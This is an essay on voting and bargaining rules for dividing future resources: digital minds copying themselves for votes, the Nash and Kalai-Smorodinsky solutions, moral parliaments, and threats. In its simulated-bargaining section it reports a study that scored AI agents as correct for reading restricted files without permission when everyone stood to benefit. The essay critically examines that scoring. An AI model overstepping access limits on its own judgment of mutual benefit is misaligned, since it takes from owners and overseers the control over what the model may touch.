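If ballots record judgements about which option is right instead of what voters want, Condorcet's jury theorem offers a separate defence of majority rule. Each voter need only be slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss. If 101 voters make independent errors and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With more voters, the first figure rises and the second falls.

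Voters' errors about values are unlikely to be independent. Suppose voters share a bias that affects a quarter of moral questions. Each voter is right 40% of the time on those questions and 60% of the time on the rest, so the average is still 55%. A majority of 101 voters is now right about 74% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 75%, because a very large electorate gets almost every question in the biased quarter wrong. Nobody could identify those questions from the vote counts, because the mistaken majorities would be just as large as the correct ones.

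A bias of this kind could have several sources. In a vote on whether people may own digital minds, every human voter stands to profit from a yes. Forethought suspects that people agree about morality partly because dissent has bad consequences for the dissenter, and that suspicion would apply to voters too. Millions of people might also consult the same AI adviser, and then their ballots would carry little more information than the adviser's opinion.

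Goldstein and Salib point out that voters in ordinary elections only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. They don't need to recognise the best policy in advance. This works only if the failure is visible and there is another election, and a permanent choice of values may offer neither.

### Who gets a ballot

Voters share some errors because not everyone affected can vote. About three in ten people are under 18. Most democracies exclude them on the understanding that they will vote later, but a single vote on permanent values would make that exclusion permanent. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals may need dedicated representatives. Parents could cast extra ballots for their children, which assumes that parents would vote differently for a child than for themselves. Children who were misrepresented can at least complain when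 they grow up, but animals such as chickens never can, and their representatives would have to rely on biologists and on their own ideas of a good life for a chicken.

Future people are harder to count because the vote may determine who they are. If the options are a future of 10 billion people with excellent lives and one of a trillion with lives barely worth living, nobody can poll future people without first deciding which future to poll. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies, and a world vote could reserve a block of ballots for a similar representative. But the representative would need a view in population ethics to choose between those futures, so whoever made the appointment would largely be choosing the answer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively propose counting the dead as well.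 They suggest that past generations might receive more than 1% of whatever humanity gets, since people can still carry out the wishes of the dead.

Whether an AI system should have a vote depends partly on whose aims it has. Goldstein and Salib would consider denying the vote to an AI built to do one person's bidding, since it would only repeat that person's ballot. An AI with its own aims has a better claim, particularly if it is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they run on or how they came into existence, but they don't infer that both must have the same political rights. *One person, one vote* also requires a way to count persons, and it is unclear how many votes to give a mind that runs on two computers by day and merges its memories at night. *Comment on "Propositions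 Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects more broadly that Bostrom and Shulman's propositions apply something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world its concepts don't fit.

### When voters can copy themselves

Digital minds would also be easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that ordinary democratic principles would give political control, including control over property and welfare payments, to whichever digital minds multiplied fastest. In the two-group example, suppose B's members are digital. If they make 41 copies in total, B's votes rise from 30 to 71, against A's 70. Under majority rule, *t* drops from 1 to 0, so A goes from having everything to having nothing. The random ballot is less sensitive, but B's chance of winning still rises from 30% to just over 50%.

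If a group of digital minds copied its members to gain votes, a rival group could do the same if its members were digital too, and the first group could then make more copies. Goldstein and Salib expect such a contest to go to whoever can buy the most computing power, which amounts to buying the election. The copies wouldn't make the electorate any wiser, because they would tend to repeat the original's mistakes. Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Conitzer and colleagues mention this property as a safeguard for votes held over the internet. But each copy of a digital mind may be a real individual with its own interests and perhaps the same moral status as the original.

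As a remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. B's 71 members would then have 30 votes in total, or about 0.42 each. This removes the incentive to multiply, but it works only if officials can trace every mind to its original, and it doesn't cover new minds that aren't modelled on anyone. It also becomes harder to defend over time, because after a century of separate lives the copies would be different people, each still with less than half a vote.

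Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the total vote of all AI systems instead. The level of the cap matters. Suppose all 100 original members are human and AI voters may hold up to a third of the total vote, which gives them at most 50 votes however many of them there are. If B builds them all to support its side, it wins by 80 to 70. The cap here has to stay below two-sevenths to prevent that. A more evenly divided society would need a lower cap, since in a 51-to-49 electorate even three AI votes for the minority could reverse the result.

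Vote counters could also give less weight to voters who resemble each other, much as the repaired reward model discounts near-identical answers. But someone making copies could vary their irrelevant traits, such as taste in music, while keeping their political views the same. The rule would also penalise humans who happened to agree with many others.

The other approach is to limit copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think governments would soon ration reproduction or make parents deposit enough money to support each child, and that similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory. Goldstein and Salib add that the law could require random variation in the political outlook of new minds. If B's 41 copies had the same mix of views as the population, about 29 would side with A, and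 B would gain nothing.

Such laws depend on the authorities being able to see what happens inside computers everywhere. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and imagine digital inspectors that search private machines, report any crime and then erase their memory of everything else. A contributor to *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, an online discussion about emulated human minds, argues that licensing would fail either way. Unlicensed copies could become a huge disenfranchised majority if they got no vote, and if every copy got full rights, the government would have to repress illegal copying brutally. Bostrom and Shulman lean towards the first approach, and would consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody had a reason to make them. This might deter illegal copying, but it would punish the copies for what their makers did.

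Representatives could vote on behalf of digital minds, as they might for animals. This assumes that the representatives are loyal and can find out what their clients need, and somebody still has to decide how many votes the representatives get. If a mind can argue its own case, having a representative vote for it looks more like exclusion than protection. Representation makes more sense for minds designed never to complain, because an outsider might notice a harm that the mind could not object to. Bostrom and Shulman think that even an intelligent being's informed consent is unreliable when somebody engineered that consent.

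Humans could also give up political control and keep a guaranteed share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if digital minds produced astronomical wealth, 0.01% of it might give humans more than 90% of what they could want. The guarantee would be hard to maintain once humans are a tiny minority. They suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it, but ask whether it is acceptable to design a voter's loyalties in advance. The same question applies to B's copies, which B also made to vote a certain way.

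All these rules would have to be in place before copying became easy. Goldstein and Salib think many of them belong in a constitution that ordinary majorities can't change, because otherwise the first bloc to reach 71 votes could repeal them. But a constitution that excludes B's copies would also make it hard to admit any minds that were wrongly excluded. Parliaments elected by men eventually gave women the vote, although this reduced men's voting power by about half. Humans might lose nearly all of their voting power if they admitted digital minds on equal terms.

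## Bargaining solutions and the moral parliament

In the two-group example, both groups would prefer a guaranteed split that gives A between 49% and 70% to the gamble of a random ballot. They could reach such a split by bargaining, which doesn't require either side to change its mind about ethics or win a majority, only to prefer the deal to having no deal. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argues that if few futures come close to the best one possible, humanity's most likely route to one of them is partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise.

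Economists describe a bargaining problem by listing the parties, the outcomes they could bring about together, the utility each party gets from each outcome, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. Here the parties are A and B, the outcomes are the possible values of *t*, and the utilities are √*t* and 1 − *t*. Suppose for now that all resources go to waste unless the groups agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Any split that gives both groups something is then better for both than no agreement, so they need a way to pick one.

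### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the agreement should meet four conditions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, restate them roughly as follows:

1. Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units makes no difference, just as a room is no warmer in Fahrenheit than in Celsius.
2. Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
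3. Symmetry: parties in identical positions get the same utility.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an outcome that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Nash proved that if the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes, only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. Other things being equal, the rule favours even gains. If one deal gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects the first.

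In the two-group example, the product is √*t* × (1 − *t*). It peaks where 1 − *t* = 2*t*, so *t* = 1/3. A gets a third of the resources and a utility of 0.58, while B gets two-thirds and a utility of 0.67. Moving another 1% of the resources to A would raise A's utility and lower B's by about 1.5% each. Nash's rule always selects such a point, where a small change helps one side by the same percentage as it hurts the other.

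A gets only a third of the resources, despite having 70% of the people, for two reasons. This version of the rule treats the two groups as equals, whatever their size. A is also easier to satisfy. Its first third of the resources already provides more than half of all the utility it could ever have, so it gains less by holding out for more.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

The fourth condition is the most controversial. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) mentions an old objection to it: a party's aspirations may depend on the most it could possibly get, so a change in that maximum might reasonably change the agreement. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky developed a rule that takes these maximums into account. It chooses the efficient outcome that gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get from any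 acceptable deal.

A and B could each get a utility of at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets √*t* equal to 1 − *t*. This gives *t* ≈ 0.38, and both groups get 62% of their maximum. Now suppose a treaty forbids A from ever holding more than half the resources. Nash's answer stays at one-third, because the treaty only removes splits that the groups weren't going to choose. But A's maximum utility falls to 0.71, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky answer drops to about 0.27. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a party therefore has a reason to resist a limit on its share even if it never expected to reach the limit.

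Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with monotonicity. Roughly, if new possibilities let a party get at least as much as before at every level of utility the other might have, and the other's best possible result stays the same, the party must not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose either party can get a utility of 1 while the other gets nothing, or both can get 0.75 from a shared plan. Nash's rule selects the shared plan. Then an invention allows a new plan that gives the first party 1 and the second 0.7. Nash's rule now selects the new plan, so the second party ends up worse off even though the invention expanded what it could have had. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule combines plans by lottery and gives both parties an expected 0.77. This difference could matter after AGI, when new technology may keep adding to the possibilities while people negotiate.

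### Scales, weights and split delegations

A simpler rule is to choose the outcome with the highest total utility. For A and B, the sum √*t* + 1 − *t* is highest at *t* = 1/4. Below that point, giving A another 1% of the resources adds more to A's utility than it takes from B's, and above it, the same transfer adds less than it takes. This sum counts each group once, but adding up the utilities of all 100 members would again give A everything.

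The allocation that maximizes the sum also depends on the units. Suppose B reports its utility on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. B's preferences haven't changed, but the highest sum is now at *t* = 0.0025, which gives A 0.25% of the resources. Nash's solution is still one-third, because multiplying every product by ten doesn't change which is largest. The sum rule therefore requires someone to judge how much a unit of A's utility is worth in units of B's. If the parties choose their own scales, each has an incentive to choose the largest scale allowed.

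Nash's rule can account for size by giving the parties weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, we raise A's gain to the power 0.7 and B's to the power 0.3 before multiplying. This gives *t* ≈ 0.54, so A gets slightly over half the resources.

Without weights, a party can gain by dividing itself. If B enters the talks as two identical delegations, its gain appears twice in the product and A's only once, so the split that maximizes the product gives A a fifth instead of a third. B could win a vote in a similar way by copying its members. Weights prevent this if the two delegations have to share B's 0.3. Each then gets 0.15, and multiplying B's gain to the power 0.15 by itself gives B's gain to the power 0.3, the same as for a single delegation.

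| Rule | A's share *t* | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, B as two delegations | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Highest sum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Nash, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

All five answers are efficient and leave both groups better off than no deal, so those two requirements don't rule any of them out. The groups would have to agree on a rule first, and each can work out which rule suits it.

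### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have used the same tools for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that such a person should imagine a parliament, and he developed the idea with Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, or how probable they think it is. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

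Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a form of utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a moral rule against eating pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being so. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it, though it is the first choice of few.

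The main rival approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The person scores each option under each moral theory, weights the scores by their credence in the theory, and picks the option with the highest total. This is the sum rule again, and it has the same problem with units. There is no accepted way to compare how bad it is to break an absolute rule against eating pork with how bad a utilitarian thinks it is to make a pig suffer.

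Newberry and Ord prefer proportional-chances voting. The delegates first bargain, and may trade votes or propose new options. They then vote, and one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority.

In the two-group example, A would have 70 delegates and B would have 30. Without a deal, the random ballot would give A an expected utility of 0.7 and B 0.3. If the delegates bargain from there by Nash's unweighted rule, they agree on a split of *t* ≈ 0.59, which gives A a utility of 0.77 and B 0.41. If all 100 delegates vote for that split, it is certain to win.

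When negotiations fail, the lottery might select an option that almost nobody wants. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Imaginary delegates can't find this out, but members of a real parliament soon would, and a majority that knew it was going to win would stop making concessions.

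The parliament can also produce circular majorities, as ordinary votes can. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

### Bargaining under moral uncertainty

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the moral parliament more precise by replacing voting with bargaining. They treat the theories as bargainers and apply Nash's rule, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it. Dividing utilitarianism into ten versions that agree about the decision doesn't change the result, because the ten weights add up to the original weight.

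It is much less clear what the disagreement point should be. If two people can't agree on the price of a house, one keeps the house and the other keeps the money, but there is no similar fallback when two theories in one person's head disagree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. Each theory might get the outcome it ranks worst among the available options, or each might get its way with a probability equal to the person's credence in it. The fallback could also be something set outside the bargaining problem, such as doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence and let the theories trade from there.

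These choices lead to very different results in the two-group example, even with the same unweighted Nash rule:

| What happens without a deal | Disagreement point (A, B) | Agreed share *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its worst outcome | 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| One random ballot decides everything | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Each group gets resources in proportion to its numbers | 0.84, 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the groups have nothing to negotiate about, because each wants only more resources and any change would hurt one of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case where trade does help. Jane is torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If half of her savings goes to each theory, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the bargain is to spend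 all her savings on those.

Using the worst outcomes as the disagreement point has a pitfall. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker torn between a theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. The table shows how each theory values three serious applications and a fourth that proposes injecting rats with random chemicals.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
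|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor families | 10 | 10 |
| Promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Random experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three applications, the worst outcomes are 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and Nash's rule selects the disease programme. Adding the rat experiments lowers the first theory's worst outcome to −50. The products are then 600 for cash and 585 for the disease programme, so the rule selects cash, even though nobody would fund the rat experiments. The grant-maker can prevent this by ignoring any option that is no better than some other option on either theory and worse on at least one, and taking the worst outcomes from the options that remain.

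One attraction of the bargaining approach is that a theory can't dominate a decision just because it implies enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost certain that insects don't feel anything, but who knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, even a tiny credence in insect suffering could make her devote her life to it. Under Nash's rule, multiplying the importance of insects by a trillion doesn't change the result. If she has two options and a 1% credence in the insect theory, and the disagreement point is the worst outcomes, she follows that theory with a 1% probability, or gives it 1% of her budget if she can divide it.

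This protection can fail if one theory has much more to lose from disagreement than another. Suppose common sense rates its favourite option at 1, the insect project at 0 and a breakdown of the talks at −200. The insect theory rates its own project at 1, and both the common-sense option and a breakdown at 0. Nash's rule then selects the insect project outright, even though the insect theory has a weight of only 1%. This happens because, for common sense, the difference between the two options is tiny compared with the loss from a breakdown.

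The results also depend on how the person groups decisions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which gives most weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives most weight to not killing. If she applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers. If she applies it to both decisions together, she lets the two die and funds the prevention of extinction, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under each theory.

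For a civilisation, this favours negotiating over star systems, population and digital minds as one package, so that each party can give way on what it cares about least. Newberry and Ord see the same advantage in large packages, but warn that a package containing every decision is too complicated for anyone to work out.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry about how Nash's rule treats gambles. If two theories each value every dollar equally, the rule rates splitting a budget in half and tossing a coin for all of it as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. Likewise, if two groups each valued every galaxy equally, the rule would rate half the universe each and a coin toss for the whole universe as equally good agreements.

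In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of the expected-choiceworthiness approach that first puts the theories on a common scale, for example by giving their scores the same spread. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), calls it an open question which of the two is better.

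### When the parties are people

Someone who models moral theories as bargainers can choose the disagreement point that gives the most sensible results. Countries and companies can't, because their disagreement point is whatever would actually happen if their talks failed, such as a war or a race to claim the stars. They may also be able to make that outcome worse for each other on purpose.

Another difference is that a theory's weight reflects how likely it is to be right, whereas a group's weight might reflect its numbers or its power. If A had 99% of the military strength and the weights matched, Nash's rule would give A 98% of the resources. This split could be a good forecast of what two armed groups would agree to, but the forecast would be a poor argument that B ought to accept it.

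A society could try to keep the moral parliament's original meaning by running one parliament for everybody, with seats based on people's average credence in each moral theory. Suppose 70 people give 60% credence to theory X and 40% to theory Y, while the other 30 are certain of Y. X then gets 42 of 100 seats and Y gets 58. If each person voted for their favourite theory instead, X would win by 70 to 30. Seating by credence uses more information about people's beliefs, but it also rewards overconfidence, because people who claim to be certain get more seats for their theory than people who admit their doubts.

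Scale invariance is also harder to defend when the parties are people rather than moral theories. Two theories may have no common unit for comparing what is at stake, but people often seem to have one. If one person needs medicine to survive and another wants a longer holiday, most people would say that the first has more at stake. Nash's rule would select the same agreement if the stakes were reversed, as long as each person's preferences among the deals and the lotteries between them stayed the same. The sum rule can take the difference into account, but only if somebody can measure it without relying on what the parties claim.

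Finally, real people, unlike moral theories, can refuse a bargain, so a group that imposes the Nash bargaining solution on another has not reached an agreement with it. Someone who neglects a plausible theory in her own deliberations may make a mistake, but she doesn't break a promise to the theory or take anything that belongs to it.

### Simulated bargaining

Billions of people can't negotiate with each other directly, but AI might negotiate on their behalf or predict what they would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) explores using such predictions in AI systems' everyday decisions. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. The paper uses the Nash product as one way to define the ideal agreement. Finding that agreement takes time and computing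 power, so the AI would choose a method by weighing its expected result against the resources it needs. It would follow an ordinary rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation when the case was unusual and the stakes were high.

Levine and colleagues tested this on four language models from 2025, using 240 stories, half "hard" and half "easy", in which an AI agent could benefit someone by breaking a rule. In one hard story, an assistant needs a figure from a colleague's restricted folder to win a million-dollar grant. The colleague is unreachable, and a faulty setting has left the file readable. They counted reading the file as correct because the harm was minor and everyone involved would benefit. In the matching easy story, the folder holds confidential genetic data and the assistant wants a date for a footnote, so they counted obeying the rule as correct.

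Each model worked under four sets of instructions. When told only to give an answer, the models did reasonably well and produced little text, but made more mistakes on the hard cases. When told to apply rules, they did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation between everyone affected, they were almost always correct but produced the most text. When told to choose between rules and negotiation, they mostly used rules for the easy cases and negotiation for the hard ones, and both their accuracy and the amount of text they produced were in between. This last approach helped the smallest model most.

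These results show that instructions can steer a model between reasoning that takes little computation and reasoning that takes more. They are weaker evidence that the models can predict real agreements. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, and in the negotiation instructions they told the models to look for mutual benefit and set aside prior assumptions about rights. In every hard case, the answer they counted as correct was to break the rule. Nobody asked people in the colleague's position whether they would have consented, and a developer might reasonably prefer an AI that never reads a restricted file.

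One model also simulated all the negotiators, so it could make the same mistake on everyone's behalf. In a similar story about a private email archive, the model DeepSeek R1 wrote that the absent owner would probably consent because she would share in the project's success, but she might care a great deal about her privacy. Levine and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard for training AI, in which separate AI debaters represent the parties and a human committee accepts or rejects the bargain they reach.

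AI delegates in a real negotiation would be closer to lawyers. Each would work from its client's wishes, could examine far more packages than a human negotiator, and would need the client's approval for the deal. Such delegates could make Jenny's kind of package deal practical for a whole civilisation. But clients with better delegates would have an advantage, and a company supplying both sides' delegates could influence both halves of the bargain.

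### What a bargain depends on

Bargaining needs neither moral truth nor convergence, but the formulas require someone to know the parties' utilities. Under Nash's rule, a party gains nothing by exaggerating the scale of its utilities, but it can still gain by lying about the shape of its utility function. If A claimed that it valued every galaxy equally, so that its utility was *t* instead of √*t*, Nash's rule would give it half the resources instead of a third, raising its true utility from 0.58 to 0.71. An AI that could read people's preferences accurately might catch the lie, but the parties would have to trust whoever ran it.

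The list of parties must also be complete. Suppose a third group, C, wants part of the universe left as a nature reserve, and its utility equals the share left unused. With three equal parties and a disagreement point of zero for each, Nash's rule gives 20% to A, 40% to B and 40% to the reserve. If C is excluded, A and B divide everything between themselves and both do better, so neither has a selfish reason to include it. Animals, future people and digital minds that don't exist yet are even easier to leave out, because they can't disrupt the talks. Others could represent them, but somebody would have to decide what these parties get if the talks fail.

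The formulas also take the disagreement point as given, however unjust it is. If B has already seized most of the resources, a deal that leaves both sides better off will preserve most of B's advantage. A civilisation could first agree on a fairer starting point, such as equal shares for everyone alive, but those who would lose from it would have to accept it or be too weak to resist.

Finally, the parties have to keep their promises. Suppose A's and B's delegates agree on *t* = 0.59 before a secret proportional-chances vote. If all of A's delegates break the deal and vote for *t* = 1 while B's keep it, A's expected utility rises from 0.77 to 0.93. If only B's delegates break it, voting for *t* = 0, B's rises from 0.41 to 0.59. Each side does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, but if both break it, their expected utilities return to 0.7 and 0.3. A public vote would solve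 the problem here, because the delegates could make their promises conditional on what the others did. But an agreement about distant galaxies would need enforcement that lasted as long as the agreement.

Stronger enforcement makes a bad deal harder to correct. The parties could include a date for renegotiation, but the new talks would start from whatever power each side had by then. If B had grown faster than A over the intervening century, B might welcome renegotiation and A might regret not having made the agreement permanent.

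## Threats and unequal power in bargaining

A bargainer can get a better deal by making failure worse for the other side. Nash's rule measures each party's gain relative to what it would get if talks failed, so making failure worse for a party increases its gain from any given deal. An extra 1% of the resources then raises that gain by a smaller percentage, so the rule gives the party less.

In the two-group example, A gets a third of the resources if both groups would have a utility of 0 when talks fail. Suppose B can credibly commit to doing something A hates if talks fail, which would leave A at −0.5 and B still at 0. Nash's rule now maximises (√*t* + 0.5) × (1 − *t*), and A's share falls from 0.33 to about 0.19. A's utility drops from 0.58 to 0.43 and B's rises from 0.67 to 0.81, without B carrying out the threat.

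MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of this kind of extortion in *Convergence and Compromise*. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. In an ordinary trade, neither side thinks the deal has made the world worse. Here Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he pays or not. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

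### Choosing threats before making demands

Nash's original theory took the disagreement point as given, but in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) he let the parties choose it. Each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. Knowing both threats, each then demands an amount of utility. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise, as *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) explains in its restatement of the game, they carry out their threats.

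Many pairs of demands are stable, because if one party insists on 60% of a prize, the other does best to ask for 40%. Nash therefore made it slightly uncertain which demands were compatible. As that uncertainty approaches zero, the only stable pair left is the Nash bargaining solution, with the threats determining what each party gets if they don't agree. Each party can work this out in advance, so it chooses the threat that will give it the best final deal.

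Suppose A and B can each make no threat or commit to leaving the other at −0.5. The table shows A's share, with the utilities of A and B in brackets.

| | A makes no threat | A threatens |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 0.33 (0.58, 0.67) | 0.50 (0.71, 0.50) |
| B threatens | 0.19 (0.43, 0.81) | 0.31 (0.56, 0.69) |

Each group does better by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, A's share is 0.31, close to its share without threats, but failure to agree would leave both groups at −0.5 instead of 0. If only B threatens, it gets a better deal even if carrying out the threat would lower its own payoff by up to about 0.58.

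This result depends on B being able to commit to its threat. Once talks have failed, B gains nothing by hurting A, so A has reason to doubt that B would carry it out. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, explain that cooperative game theory assumes parties can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements.

A reputation for stubbornness can sometimes replace the assumption about threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, model two parties who keep affecting each other while they bargain. Each party has a small chance of being stubborn by nature, and a calculating party can pretend to be. To do so, it demands its share under Nash's theory, accepts nothing less, and takes its threatened action in every round until the other side gives in. When real stubbornness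 is very rare, this strategy guarantees a party almost exactly that share. The parties still need a binding contract at the end, because without one the theory allows many different divisions.

AI could make threats easier to believe. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that groups might modify themselves, or make binding commitments, so that they would produce things other groups consider bad unless those groups met their demands.

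### When somebody carries out a threat

If both sides understand the situation perfectly, they settle and nobody carries out a threat. But talks can fail when each side expects the other to back down. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Their employers prefer different times, but either would accept a third time rather than not meet. If each assistant is confident that the other will yield to a firm demand, each commits to its own employer's favourite time and the meeting never happens.

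Suppose B's threat produces the agreed split 90% of the time, but in the other 10% talks fail and B carries it out. A's expected utility falls from about 0.43 to 0.34, and B's from about 0.81 to 0.73. B still does better than the 0.67 it would have got for certain without threatening. B gains by threatening as long as talks fail less than about 18% of the time, so it may knowingly accept a substantial risk of disaster for A.

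How much damage threats would do to the future if carried out depends on how the correct moral view adds up value. If the view is unbounded, more good things always make the future better. Bounded views, on which there is a limit to how good the future can get, can be joint or separate. Joint views subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, while separate views have one limit for goods and another for bads. Views also differ in how heavily bads weigh against goods.

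To compare these views, suppose 98% of resources go to good things and 2% to carrying out threats. Suppose also that on the bounded views, 1% of resources is enough to reach a limit. The last column shows whether MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade and compromise would lead to a near-best future if executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| How the view counts value | Value in the example | Near-best future? |
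|---|---|---|
| Bounded, added jointly, equal weight | The maximum | Likely |
| Bounded, added jointly, bads count 100 times as much | Below zero | Unlikely |
| Goods and bads added separately, with equal limits | Zero | Unlikely, and zero at best |
| Goods limited, bads unlimited, added separately | Below zero | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded, equal weight | 96% of the maximum | Uncertain |
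| Unbounded, bads count 100 times as much | Below zero | Unlikely |

On the view that good and bad have separate, equal limits, spending the first 1% of resources on threats does as much harm as the most possible good could make up for, so the remaining resources can't produce a net gain. On the unbounded view that weighs good and bad equally, the threats do little damage. Whether the outcome is good on that view is still uncertain, because the people who hold it might control too few resources, and other groups might want to use the rest quite differently.

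MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if people could prevent such threats, only the unbounded views would miss out on a near-best future. But they say they have "not particularly dug into this issue", and that there is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. They analyse what would follow if threats used up some of the future's resources, but don't estimate how likely that is.

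### Refusing, forbidding and ignoring threats

If A could convince B that it never gives in to threats, B would have no reason to make one. Even occasional refusal can be enough. In the example, a credible 20% chance that A would refuse and talks would fail makes the threat unprofitable for B. But B has to learn of A's policy before it commits to the threat. If B commits first, or doesn't believe A, refusing leads to the harm that A wanted to prevent. B could also adopt a policy of punishing everyone who refuses, which would put the two groups in the same position as the AI assistants, with far more at stake.

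A also has to decide what counts as a threat. If B says it will walk away unless it gets two-thirds of the resources, B may only be bargaining hard. A group that treated every tough demand as extortion would miss many deals it would have been glad to accept.

A law against threats would need courts that could recognise them and an authority strong enough to punish those who make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all groups would agree to such a system, or that it would be stable. In the two-group example, whether B would agree depends on whether A can threaten it too. Suppose talks fail one time in ten whether or not anyone makes a threat. If both groups can threaten, a ban raises A's expected utility from 0.45 to 0.52 and B's from 0.57 to 0.60, so both should want it. If only B can threaten, a ban lowers B's expected utility from 0.73 to 0.60, so B would refuse. Agreement is therefore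 least likely when only the stronger side can make threats, which is also when the weaker side most needs a ban.

The groups could instead calculate the split from a fixed disagreement point, regardless of what either would do if talks failed. Threats then can't affect the calculation, but the choice of point can affect the split more than a threat does. A's share under Nash's rule is 0.33 if the disagreement point gives both groups nothing, and 0.70 if it gives them shares in proportion to their numbers. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes two ways to choose the point. Theorists can list conditions that it should meet, or analyse what players would do in a game without binding agreements. Nash used both methods to justify starting from the parties' threats, so neither excludes threats by itself.

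One way to exclude threats would be to start bargaining from what each party would do if the other didn't exist. Alice would have no reason to mistreat animals in a world without Bob, so her threat to do so wouldn't count. But she could claim to enjoy mistreating them, or modify herself so that she really did.

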